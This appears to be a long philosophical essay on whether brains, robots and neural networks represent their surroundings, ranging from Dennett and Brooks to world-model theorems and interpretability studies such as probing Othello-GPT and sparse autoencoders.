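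### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett tried to find a position between treating content as a hidden fact about the brain and treating it as something we make up. He observed that we can often predict what people will do by assuming they will act sensibly given their beliefs and desires. He called this strategy the *intentional stance*, and argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that the patterns it reveals are real.

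He counts a pattern as real if it allows a more efficient description than a list of every detail. Suppose 100 lights in a row alternate between on and off, except for three mistakes. A full list takes 100 bits. We could instead state the rule and give the positions of the three mistakes, which take 7 bits each, or 21 in total. The alternation is a real pattern despite the mistakes, and someone who only had the list might miss it.

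You might predict that a friend will be at the bus stop at nine o'clock because she wants to get to work and believes that a bus is coming. Someone who could track every particle in her body might make the same prediction with vastly more effort, but miss what today has in common with a day when she cycled to work. For Dennett, if attributing the belief lets us predict what she does and see such patterns, that is enough to make it true that she has it. We don't have to find a separate state in her brain with the same content.

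Saying that the governor wants to keep the engine at a certain speed adds little, because two short equations already predict what it will do in more detail. So Dennett's approach suggests a rough answer to Ramsey: attributing content is worthwhile when it captures a pattern we would otherwise miss.

But more than one description can capture a pattern, as we saw with the brain state that could mean "horse" or "horse or cow at night". Dennett thought that if two descriptions did equally well overall, there might be no further fact about which was right.

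### Waiting for a cancelled bus

Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, think that this is too permissive, and that content is real. Their main example is a student, Alice, who waits for a bus to her university. The stop is just a pole with no timetable, and she remembers that the bus usually comes at 9:05. The bus company cancelled the service yesterday, but she doesn't know that. They argue as follows:

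1. Alice is rational, in the sense that she chooses suitable means to her goals.
2. If she is rational and represents her situation well enough, she will choose means that are likely to work.
3. Waiting at this stop isn't likely to work.
4. So she doesn't represent her situation well enough.

Showing that Alice doesn't represent her situation well enough doesn't establish that she has a false belief, because the same is true of a doorstop, which doesn't represent anything. We have to add that something about her explains why she is waiting at this pole at this time, and that her memory of the bus is the best explanation. This is plausible, and Bielecka and Miłkowski make a good point against the intentional stance, which traditionally starts by assuming that people's beliefs are true, whereas Alice's behaviour looks rational because of a false belief.

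Dennett could accept the false belief and still deny that any particular brain state has its content. So Bielecka and Miłkowski add an argument about learning without awareness. They cite experiments in which people held back an action in response to signals masked so that they didn't consciously see them. If people gradually get better at such a task, their conscious beliefs about the signals can't explain the improvement. Bielecka and Miłkowski conclude that some mechanism in the brain must be correcting its own misrepresentations.

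They don't think every correction involves representation. The governor corrects the engine's speed, but they agree with van Gelder that it doesn't represent that speed. If a rusty hinge holds the arms at 38 degrees while the spindle turns at 6 radians a second, the valve stays too far open, and nothing in the governor can detect that the angle is wrong for the speed.

Suppose we add a small generator whose voltage rises with the engine's speed, and a device that compares the voltage with the arm angle and adjusts the valve if they don't match. Bielecka and Miłkowski suggest that a controller with two independent indicators of speed could track accuracy, which they think a mechanism must do to be sensitive to content.

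They apply the same standard to neural networks. They deny that training a network to reduce its loss is enough to make its internal states represent anything. Many networks stop changing once training ends, and often nothing in them detects errors. They think a network that kept updating itself in response to its errors might be able to track accuracy.

This would give content a job of the kind Ramsey wanted. A mechanism could succeed because its states were accurate, and improve because it detected when they weren't. But Egan could reply that the device with the generator only responds to a mismatch between a voltage and an angle, both inside the machine. If the generator is faulty, the device may "correct" an angle that was right. If both indicators fail in the same way, it will do nothing.

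With only the arms, it was hard to say whether the valve was responding to the speed or just to the angle. The second indicator helps because the angle can now be compared with the voltage, and both depend on the speed, so "speed" seems a better candidate for the content. This doesn't settle what the content is, because both also depend on how fast the spindle is turning, and Egan can include all these connections in her explanation without calling any of them content. Bielecka and Miłkowski acknowledge that they assume a computational view of the mind and haven't given a general argument against treating rationality and learning themselves as useful fictions.

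### What scientists mean by "representation"

If content plays a specific role in explanations of the brain, we might expect brain scientists to have a clear idea of what counts as a representation. Favela and Machery (2023) tested this with a survey in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. The survey drew 736 complete responses. After exclusions, the main analysis covered about 520 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers (a figure inferred from the published statistics).

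Participants read about experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures, for example of faces. They then rated six descriptions of the response on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Two were causal (the brain *responds to* or *processes* the faces), and three implied aboutness (its activity *represents*, *is about* or *identifies* them). The sixth was that the activity *carries information* about them.

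In three of the studies, different participants read different versions of the story. The fourth had only one version and asked about mistakes.

| What the story varied or described | Result for "represents" or "misrepresents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | No clear difference for neuroscientists or psychologists |
| A response only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more if it was only to faces; no significant difference for neuroscientists |
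| Only a correlation, or also a role in a wider network | No clear difference |
| An area for faces that once responds to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject "misrepresents"; philosophers were less unwilling |

Neuroscientists and psychologists generally accepted the causal descriptions and "carries information", but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed with "represents". Their answers on "represents" clustered around the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet an overwhelming majority in all three fields said that cognition involves representations.

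Favela and Machery tentatively conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise and that scientists may need to reform it or stop using it, though they don't say which. In their earlier preprint, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), they went further, claiming that researchers seem to use the concept in "unclear and confused ways".

The results support the more cautious version. Someone with a clear but demanding idea of representation might also choose the middle of the scale, because none of the stories described an intervention on the brain area that changed what a person did. But if these participants thought use mattered, we would expect them to agree more when the story gave the area a role in a wider network, and the study found no sign of this.

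The answers about mistakes are surprising, because most philosophers think nothing can represent unless it can misrepresent. But a single response to a house could look like random noise, which isn't obviously a mistake about anything. The people who chose to take part may also have been unusual, and some may have been cautious because they knew philosophers were asking.

The near-agreement that cognition involves representations is hard to interpret too, because many people might agree with the claim and mean quite different things by it. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Ben Baker finds it odd that Favela and Machery use the label "mainstream representationalism" for the wide use of a concept when we aren't sure what its users are committed to.

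In a 2023 commentary on the study, Richmond makes a more basic objection, that scientists don't use concepts only to sort things into kinds. Some researchers model misinformation as a spreading virus, and others model traffic as a fluid. Asking the traffic researchers whether traffic is a fluid wouldn't tell us how much the comparison helps them.

Richmond thinks talk of representation helps in a similar way, by letting us use the structure of one thing as a model of another. One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of the Sun and Moon. Researchers describe a pin and slot in the device as representing an irregularity in the Moon's motion. From this description, they know which mathematical model to try and which parts of the device to compare with which parts of the model. They can do this without first deciding whether the pin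 and slot really represent the Moon's motion.

To test this idea about the brain, we would need a different kind of experiment from Favela and Machery's. Researchers could describe a group of cells to some scientists as a map and to others in purely causal terms, then see which scientists better predicted the animal's behavior.

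## Can a capable system manage without representing its surroundings?

A steam governor does only one job, whether or not its arms represent the engine's speed. Some robots and animals find their way around cluttered rooms or intercept moving objects, and they can seem more likely to need an inner picture of their surroundings.

### A robot that stole drinks cans

Early mobile robots usually built a map from what their sensors detected, planned a route on it, and then followed the plan. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the map was a mistake. His paper *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes robots made of layers that all run at once, each connecting perception directly to action.

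One layer might steer the robot away from anything nearby, and another might make it wander. A third could send it towards distant open space while the first steers it around obstacles on the way. If someone moves a chair, the robot senses the chair in its new place and has no map to correct. Brooks called this using the world as its own model.

Neumann (2023), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, gives the example of Herbert, a robot that collected empty drinks cans from offices. One part of Herbert found a can and drove the robot up to it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Herbert could therefore pick up a can without recording where it was.

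Herbert did have internal states that varied with its surroundings. The signal from its hand depended on whether something was between the fingers, and that signal made the hand close. The signal could count as a representation by the standard Baker and colleagues call Level 3. Brooks thought such representations exist only in the mind of the observer.

Rodney Brooks's main target in "Intelligence without Representation" was narrower than the title suggests. He rejected the traditional assumption that a robot needs one objective model, with an entry for each thing in the world. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later remark that people often criticised him for advocating no representation at all. He also wrote that representation was the wrong unit for building "the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems", which leaves room for it in the other parts.

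### Running to catch a ball

A baseball outfielder can get to where a high ball will come down without predicting anything. The more obvious theory is that the fielder's brain uses a model of how balls fly to predict the landing point.

Suppose the ball flies straight towards the fielder, stays in the air for 4 seconds and covers 20 metres of ground each second. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity as 10 m/s², its height above the fielder's eyes after t seconds is 5t(4 − t) metres, and it lands 80 metres from the batter. A fielder who is already standing there looks up at the ball at an angle α, where

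tan α = height / distance = 5t(4 − t) / (20(4 − t)) = t/4.

So the tangent rises by the same amount every second. It doesn't if the fielder stands still anywhere else:

| Fielder's distance from the batter | tan α after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m (ball will land behind) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 80 m (ball will land here) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 m (ball will land in front) | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

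The fielder can therefore run backwards when the tangent's rise speeds up and forwards when it slows down. If this keeps the tangent rising steadily, the fielder will end up in the right place to catch the ball. When the ball comes down to eye level, its height above the eyes is zero, so the tangent can still be rising only if the distance has also shrunk to zero.

This theory, *optical acceleration cancellation*, comes from a suggestion Chapman made in 1968. Michaels and Oudejans (1992), in *The Optics and Actions of Catching Fly Balls*, filmed people catching balls thrown by hand and found that their movements cancelled the acceleration until just before the catch. For balls that go to one side, McLeod, Reed and Dienes add that fielders also control how fast they have to turn to keep looking at the ball. The researchers couldn't distinguish the paths of a simulated fielder that followed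 both rules from those of real fielders.

McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How baseball outfielders determine where to run to catch fly balls*, objected that people are bad at judging acceleration. They proposed that fielders instead run so that the ball's image moves in a straight line. In this theory too, fielders don't need to predict where the ball will land.

All three theories predict similar paths for ordinary balls. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) distinguished between them by changing the flight of virtual balls in mid-air. The participants, twelve experienced players according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2010), ran in a way that fitted the predictions of optical acceleration cancellation. Fink and colleagues concluded that catching a ball doesn't require an internal model of its trajectory.

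This is good evidence against a model of the ball's flight, but not against all representation. To follow the rule, the fielder needs an internal state that depends on whether the tangent is speeding up. That state also indicates whether the ball will land behind them, and makes them run back if so. A teleosemanticist could say the state represents the ball as going over the fielder's head.

### Basic minds without content

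Hutto and Myin would deny that the fielder's state represents anything. Hutto and Myin (2013), in *Radicalizing Enactivism*, defend the view that basic minds, including those of animals and much of our own perception and action, respond to the world without content. Roughly, they argue:

1. In basic minds, we find internal states that covary with things outside.
2. A state can covary with something without being true or false of it.
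3. So if those states have content, something else must give it to them.
4. No existing theory explains in scientifically acceptable terms what that would be.

They call the gap in step 4 the *Hard Problem of Content* and conclude that we should stop attributing content to basic minds. Salis (2022) summarises the point in *The given and the hard problem of content*: covariation is scientifically respectable but doesn't amount to content.

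Few philosophers would now dispute step 2, but step 4 is much more controversial, because teleosemantics was meant to supply what covariation lacks. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution can set up a frog to respond to flies, so that snapping at a pellet is a kind of failure. They deny that this failure makes anything in the frog false, any more than a heart's failure to beat makes something in the heart false.

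Millikan could answer that, unlike a heartbeat, the frog's signal guides another mechanism whose success depends on what is happening elsewhere. The tongue misses its food if there is no fly where the signal guides it. It's hard to see what more Hutto and Myin could require of a representation, unless they think only something like a sentence can be false.

They do think that content comes with public language, as the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. Because they accept that speakers' thoughts have content, they avoid the simplest version of the charge that denying content refutes itself. But they then have to explain how a community of creatures without content could acquire it. Correcting one another's words may help create a standard of truth, but correcting a word usually involves knowing what it was supposed to mean.

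### Thinking about what isn't there

Herbert and the outfielder both deal with things that are in front of them. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, reply to the sceptics that some tasks are different. Their "representation-hungry" tasks come in two kinds:

- The task concerns something absent, non-existent or merely possible, such as next year's holiday or what would happen if you left your job.
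- The task concerns something present whose instances have no simple physical feature in common, such as which objects in a room are valuable.

A ball can guide a fielder's running because light from it keeps reaching the fielder's eyes. No light arrives from next year's holiday, so something else has to guide the planning for it. Valuable objects do reflect light to your eyes, but a painting and a ring reflect it quite differently. To treat both as valuable, you seem to need some internal state that both of them produce.

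A sceptic can answer that the stand-in may be outside the head, such as a calendar or a list. This helps with some tasks, but many people can think about next year without a calendar. A better reply is that an internal state can make up for something's absence without having content. Suppose passing a red post flips a switch inside a robot, and an hour later the switch makes the robot turn left at a junction. The switch connects the turn to a post the robot can no longer sense, but we could explain this the same way we explained the doorbell.

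The reply becomes less convincing as the task gets more flexible. If the robot could use the state of its switch to find the post again, to avoid it, or to work out a new route when someone blocks the corridor, the switch would start to look like a representation of the post's location. Clark and Toribio expect such gradual differences. They think the sceptics claim more than their evidence supports, but also that we should recognise a continuum of degrees and types of representation instead of sorting systems into those that represent and those that don't.

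### A theorem about regulators

Some researchers have tried to prove that a successful system must contain a model. The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

The temperature inside a greenhouse depends on the weather and on how a controller heats or cools the greenhouse in response. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by the outcome's entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same event in the same way.

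The proof is short. Suppose that on cold days the controller sometimes brings the greenhouse to 18°C and sometimes to 20°C. The temperature would vary less if the controller always aimed for whichever of these is more common overall, so the controller wasn't optimal. An optimal controller must therefore produce the same temperature on every cold day. If it has two ways of doing so, we can remove one without changing the temperature. That leaves a rule with one response for each kind of weather.

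That rule is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a "model". It needn't allow anyone to predict the weather, or even to distinguish a cold day from a hot one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the rule could prescribe the same response to everything. A heater that is permanently off would then be a model of the weather, provided that no other controller could keep the temperature more constant.

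The theorem also doesn't cover optimal regulators that are more complicated than they need to be, and a greenhouse that is always freezing meets its standard for perfect regulation. Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the brain must model its environment. In their sense of "model", a brain that contained only reflexes could do this.

### What a robot's first move reveals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a much stronger theorem, which implies that a sufficiently general agent can't do without a world model. This directly challenges Brooks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, but Richens and colleagues define it precisely as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state of the world will lead to each possible next state.

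They make the following assumptions:

- The world has a limited number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to a door, pushing it and finding it open, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.
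- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its *failure rate*.
- The agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances.

Now suppose that a door opens on 70% of pushes, and we want to find out whether a robot has learned this. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- It beeps first, then pushes the door ten times, and the door opens at most r times.
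- It flashes a light first, then pushes the door ten times, and the door opens more than r times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its only relevant choice is whether to begin with the beep or the flash. If r is 6, beginning with the beep has a 35% chance of success and beginning with the flash has a 65% chance, so an optimal robot flashes. If r is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it beeps. We give the robot the same goal with different values of r, find that it switches from flashing to beeping at 7, and estimate that the door opens about seven times in ten.

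We can infer less from the choices of a less capable robot. If its failure rate is 0.5, it may beep when r is 6, because 35% is more than half of 65%. It may also flash when r is 7, so the switch could come anywhere from 6 to 8.

If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate we recover, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101 gives an error of at most 0.068. Halving that error takes about four times the depth. A robot with a failure rate of 0.9 must maintain that rate on goals up to depth 901 to give the same accuracy. So even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it succeeds often enough at very long tasks.

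The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the first robot's estimate could be wrong by 0.0047, almost five times the true probability. There is no guarantee for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

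They also tested the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### How general does the agent have to be?

The proof uses unusual goals that few robots will ever face, such as choosing between making a door open at most six times and making it open more than six times. Doing well at them is close to answering questions about probabilities well, so it is less surprising that we can recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) makes a similar point, and adds that an agent that is optimal for a single reward needs only partial information about the world.

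The theorem doesn't apply to Herbert or the outfielder, because collecting cans and catching balls don't require being good at every goal, or even at the particular set of n goals that the proof uses. It does count against the hope that we could reach general intelligence by adding layers like Herbert's without the whole system coming to encode a model.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents meet the condition. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, an agent that ignores its history and isn't optimal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They propose looking instead for particular transitions that an agent has mastered, such as opening one door. For these, part of the error shrinks as 1/n, faster than in the original theorem, but another part depends on δ and remains however deep the goals are. Their test also compares the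 agent's choices with the true probability, so we have to know that probability before we can certify the agent's model of it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't always tell which state they are in. The result holds even if every state looks the same. A robot that moved at random would eventually push the door ten times without noticing, so it would still need only the right first move. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals concern the door itself. If they concerned only what the robot observes, the robot could act optimally without knowing the world behind its observations. Similarly, Karl's choices fitted a normal world and a bubble equally well.

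### A thermostat with beliefs

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that covers every successful regulator, however simple. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when the heater is off. We want the room to stay between 18°C and 21°C, so a sensor turns the heater on at 18°C and off at 21°C.

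If the system starts properly, the heater is on only at 18, 19 or 20 degrees, and off only at 19, 20 or 21. Virgo and colleagues show that an observer can always interpret a list like this as a set of beliefs. When the heater is on, we interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees. If a minute passes without a signal from the sensor, the room must now be at 19 or 20, which fits that belief. If the sensor signals 21, the heater goes off, and we now interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19, 20 or 21.

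The thermostat's "beliefs" change as a reasonable person's would, except that they sometimes leave out things that person could have worked out. They also always imply that the room is at an acceptable temperature. Virgo and colleagues prove that a system is a good regulator if and only if we can interpret it this way.

In Virgo and colleagues' account, the observer decides what to count as the agent, what its goal is, and which successful starting conditions to consider. Like Dennett, whose intentional stance they cite, they think that the patterns behind an interpretation are real, but that the interpretation belongs partly to the observer. A doorstop is also a good regulator, so we can interpret it as believing that the door is where it should be. The doorstop has only one state, so this belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs depend on each new clue. Virgo and colleagues think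 this difference matters more than whether a system has a model at all, but they don't yet have a precise account of it.

The accuracy of the thermostat's beliefs is also suspicious, because we obtained them by listing the temperatures at which the heater is on during successful regulation, so they can't be false while regulation succeeds. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 10 degrees, the thermostat's belief becomes false, but only because we chose to describe it in terms of the conditions in which the thermostat works.

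### From a model in the behaviour to content inside

Richens and colleagues' result depends less on the observer, because anyone who follows their method will recover the same probabilities. The robot also makes its first move before it has pushed the door, so it can't yet be using the door itself in place of a model, and the information must already be in the robot.

But the model needn't be in any one internal state. The robot could work from an enormous list that gives an action for every goal and history. The entry for r = 6 is "flash" and the entry for r = 7 is "beep". We can work out from these two entries that the door opens about 70% of the time, but neither entry represents 70%, and the robot uses only one at a time. The robot's behaviour as a whole encodes a model, although nothing inside the robot has to represent how often the door opens.

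A real robot with wide abilities probably wouldn't work like this. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so it would be far more efficient to store the probability once and calculate with it. That is a good reason to expect something like a stored estimate in a very general agent, but the argument rests on efficiency and isn't part of the theorem.

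The theorem doesn't settle what would count as the robot's own mistake either. If the robot switches at 6 instead of 7, it may have the wrong estimate, or it may have the right one and plan badly. Richens and colleagues describe a variation in which the agent acts almost optimally by the standards of its own model. The same method then recovers that model even if it is false, so we can say that the agent is wrong about the door. But this variation assumes that the agent has a model of its own. They also say that their main theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model and doesn't support deeper claims about what it knows.

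None of these theorems shows that a state inside a system has content. Hutto and Myin could accept all of them, since the theorems concern a rule for responding, information we can extract from behaviour, and an interpretation we can adopt. They are a bigger problem for Brooks, because an agent that is good enough at choosing between distant outcomes must hold some information about the world internally.

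## How do interpretability researchers decide what a network represents?

Richens and colleagues' method recovers a model of the world from an agent's choices, but it doesn't locate that model inside the agent. We can infer even less from ordinary behaviour. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) imagines Maha picking up her children from school on her way home, starting from somewhere new. She may have used a map, tried every possible street, or followed a rule like "take every right turn" that happens to work in her town. If she hadn't arrived, she might still have had a good map but run into roadworks.

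To find out how a network does something, researchers have to look at its activations and work out what, if anything, those numbers stand for.

### Training a probe

To find out whether the first layer of a translation program carries information about the language of the input, researchers can run thousands of English and French sentences through the program, record the layer's activations for each sentence, and label each set of activations "English" or "French". They then train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the label from the activations, and test it on new sentences. A linear probe computes a weighted total of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest total.

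If the probe does well, the layer contains information about the language. But the probe may have done much of the computation itself. In the extreme case we saw earlier, unrestricted mappings matched untrained networks to almost any algorithm. Yetman compares the problem to a scavenger hunt. Someone cleverer than you may be able to follow clues that you can't, but if a child can follow them, you probably can too. This is why researchers prefer simple probes. A simple probe's failure, however, is weak evidence that the network can't use the information, since you may be able to follow clues that a child can't.

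A probe might also succeed by memorising its examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. For instance, you could give every English word a random number from 1 to 10, so that "dog" is always 7 and "run" is always 2. The network can't have learned these numbers, because you made them up afterwards. A probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which number. If it does about as well on this task as on the real one, its success on the real one is weak evidence about the network.

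A third problem is that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property researchers are looking for. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. They had apparently found a feature that correlates with truth in simple statements but not in negated ones. Yetman replies that such a probe still finds information about truth, if only indirectly. That seems right, but anyone who concluded that the activations represented truth would have been wrong about what they represented.

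Even a perfect probe provides only what Baker and colleagues call Level 2 evidence, so researchers also need to intervene on the activations.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment to do both uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times during a game, so you can't tell its current colour just from who placed it.

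In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games. Each game was a list of random legal moves, written in a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square that is empty at the start. The input didn't describe the board or specify that C4 is next to B4. Training rewarded the model only for predicting the next move, not for playing well.

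After training, the move Othello-GPT rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The copy can't have memorised those games, but its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong in every layer, and 27% to 29% wrong on an untrained network. (Always answering "empty" would be wrong about half the time, so even random weights preserve some information about the moves.) A nonlinear probe, a tiny network with two layers, got only 1.7% of the squares wrong in the seventh layer of the trained network, compared with 26.2% in the same layer of the untrained network.

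The probes were equally powerful on the trained and untrained networks. If the nonlinear probe had been computing the board state itself from traces of the moves, we would expect it to have done much better on the untrained network than it did.

### Changing the colour of one disc

Suppose it's Black's turn, and one row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If Othello-GPT uses an internal board to find its moves, changing the white disc to black on that board should make the model stop treating the move as legal, unless the move also traps a disc in another direction.

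Li and colleagues made changes like this by adjusting the activations x in small steps until the probe reported the new colour:

x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's answer is from the board Li and colleagues wanted, and α sets the size of the step. Changing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also use information from before the change and could restore the old colour. So they repeated the change in every layer from the fourth to the last.

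They did this for 1,000 positions. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, they took the ten moves the model now rated highest and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. It is hard to see how the model could find the right moves on an impossible board unless it was using the states that the probe had read.

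Li and colleagues also changed one square at a time to see which squares a move depended on. For the model trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered for a model trained on games between championship players.

Interventions can still mislead. Yetman points out that a house may burn down because of a kitchen fire and a lightning strike at the same time, so preventing only one would not save the house. Similarly, a network may do the same calculation in two places, and changing one may have no effect even though the network uses both. An intervention can also change more than you intended, because the same activations may carry information about several things. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, whose 2023 paper Yetman discusses, suggests checking for this with other probes. If you change the colour of one disc,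 the output of a probe for a different property should not change.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. The model represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. This makes sense in Othello, because the rules are the same for both players.

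A disc is black if it belongs to the current player on Black's turn or to the opponent on White's turn. A linear probe can't combine ownership and turn in this way, because it gives ownership the same weight on every turn. To identify black discs, it would have to count current-player ownership as evidence for "black" on Black's turns and against it on White's.

Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the probes got up to 99.6% of the squares right. The best linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" got 75% right, roughly what you'd get by recognising all the empty squares and guessing the colours of the others.

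They could then change a disc by adding a single fixed pattern v to the activations in each layer,

x′ = x + αv,

where v is the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours". This worked about as well as the earlier method, with 0.10 errors per position instead of 2.72. Adding the pattern for "empty" removed a disc from the internal board, which left only 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the change.

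Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine finding a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We might call this a nonlinear representation of distance, but Newton's law of gravity uses the square of the distance, so the square may be the more natural quantity for a network that calculates gravity.

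### What has happened to the Othello board since?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board as well as how to play, and that the models learned very similar features. Accuracy reached 99% with a method that doesn't train the probe on labelled boards. They consider this much stronger evidence than the original experiments. The result is unlikely to be peculiar to one model, but the features could also be similar because all seven models found the same shortcuts.

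Even the original model shows signs of using shortcuts. If it always worked out its moves from the board, the whole board should become readable in an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the legal moves often became readable first. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves, so the model might find them without knowing every disc. But changing the model's representation of the board at that stage still changed its moves, with 0.112 errors per position instead of 1.988. The model therefore seems to use the board alongside other methods. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites another study of Othello that describes the model's calculations as "bags of heuristics", not a coherent model of the game.

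### Features nobody thought to look for

A probe can only find what somebody decided to look for, and at first nobody looked for "mine". A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that divides activations into candidate features without being told what they are. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from a long list of fixed patterns d₁, d₂, and so on:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The number a₁ is the strength of the first pattern for the current input. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding x badly and for using many patterns at once, so most strengths are zero for any given input. The list can therefore contain many more patterns than the layer has activations. Researchers look at the inputs that make a pattern strong and name the pattern after whatever those inputs seem to have in common.

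Yetman describes how Templeton and colleagues applied this method in 2024 to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. One feature seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its original strength, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and identified itself as the bridge. Another feature seemed to stand for brain sciences. The model normally named physics as the most interesting science, but when they increased this feature's strength, it named neuroscience.

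These interventions show that the features can affect what the model writes. They are weaker evidence about what a feature does in ordinary use, because ten times the original strength may be far outside the normal range.

The names given to features are even less reliable. Researchers have also found autoencoder features in untrained networks. The networks can't have learned these features, but the features could still respond to particular words, because random weights preserve some information about the input, as they did with the Othello moves. In a 2026 replication, a feature for coffee also fired on coffins. Both words begin with the same four letters, so the feature may respond more to spelling than to the drink. Reading only the sentences about coffee wouldn't reveal this, just as showing a horse detector only horses wouldn't reveal that it also responds to cows at night.

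### Does the Othello board count as a representation?

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to do its task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

The Othello board meets the first two criteria. Probes can read it from the model's activations, and changing it there changes the model's moves. The interventions also created something like a misrepresentation, because the activations indicated a black disc where the real game had a white one, and the model chose moves that suited the black disc.

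A mistake that the researchers didn't cause would be better evidence. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate late in the game, but this might be because the model didn't need to finish working out the board, or because the probe read it badly. If the model made an illegal move that would have been legal on the board the probe read, we would have a stronger reason to say that the model itself had got the board wrong.

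Yetman would drop the third criterion. On Yetman's reading, Harding includes it because correct representations should explain success and incorrect ones should explain failure. Yetman uses a map of Toronto to argue that success and failure depend on how you use a representation as well as on whether it's correct. You can get lost with an accurate map, like the driver who held a correct map upside down. You can also do perfectly well with a map that is right only about the highways, as long as you stay on them.

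I think this is a good objection to Harding's reason but not to the criterion. Both of Yetman's maps can be wrong, and the second one is wrong about most of the city. The criterion requires only that error be possible, not that it always lead to failure. Yetman also points out that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false. But when you know that it's raining, the belief that counts as knowledge could have been false if the weather had been different.

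Yetman's own account has four conditions, which together are enough for a state to represent something:

- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system is able to exploit that information.
- Exploiting it makes possible robust behaviour related to the thing, meaning behaviour that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt.
- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

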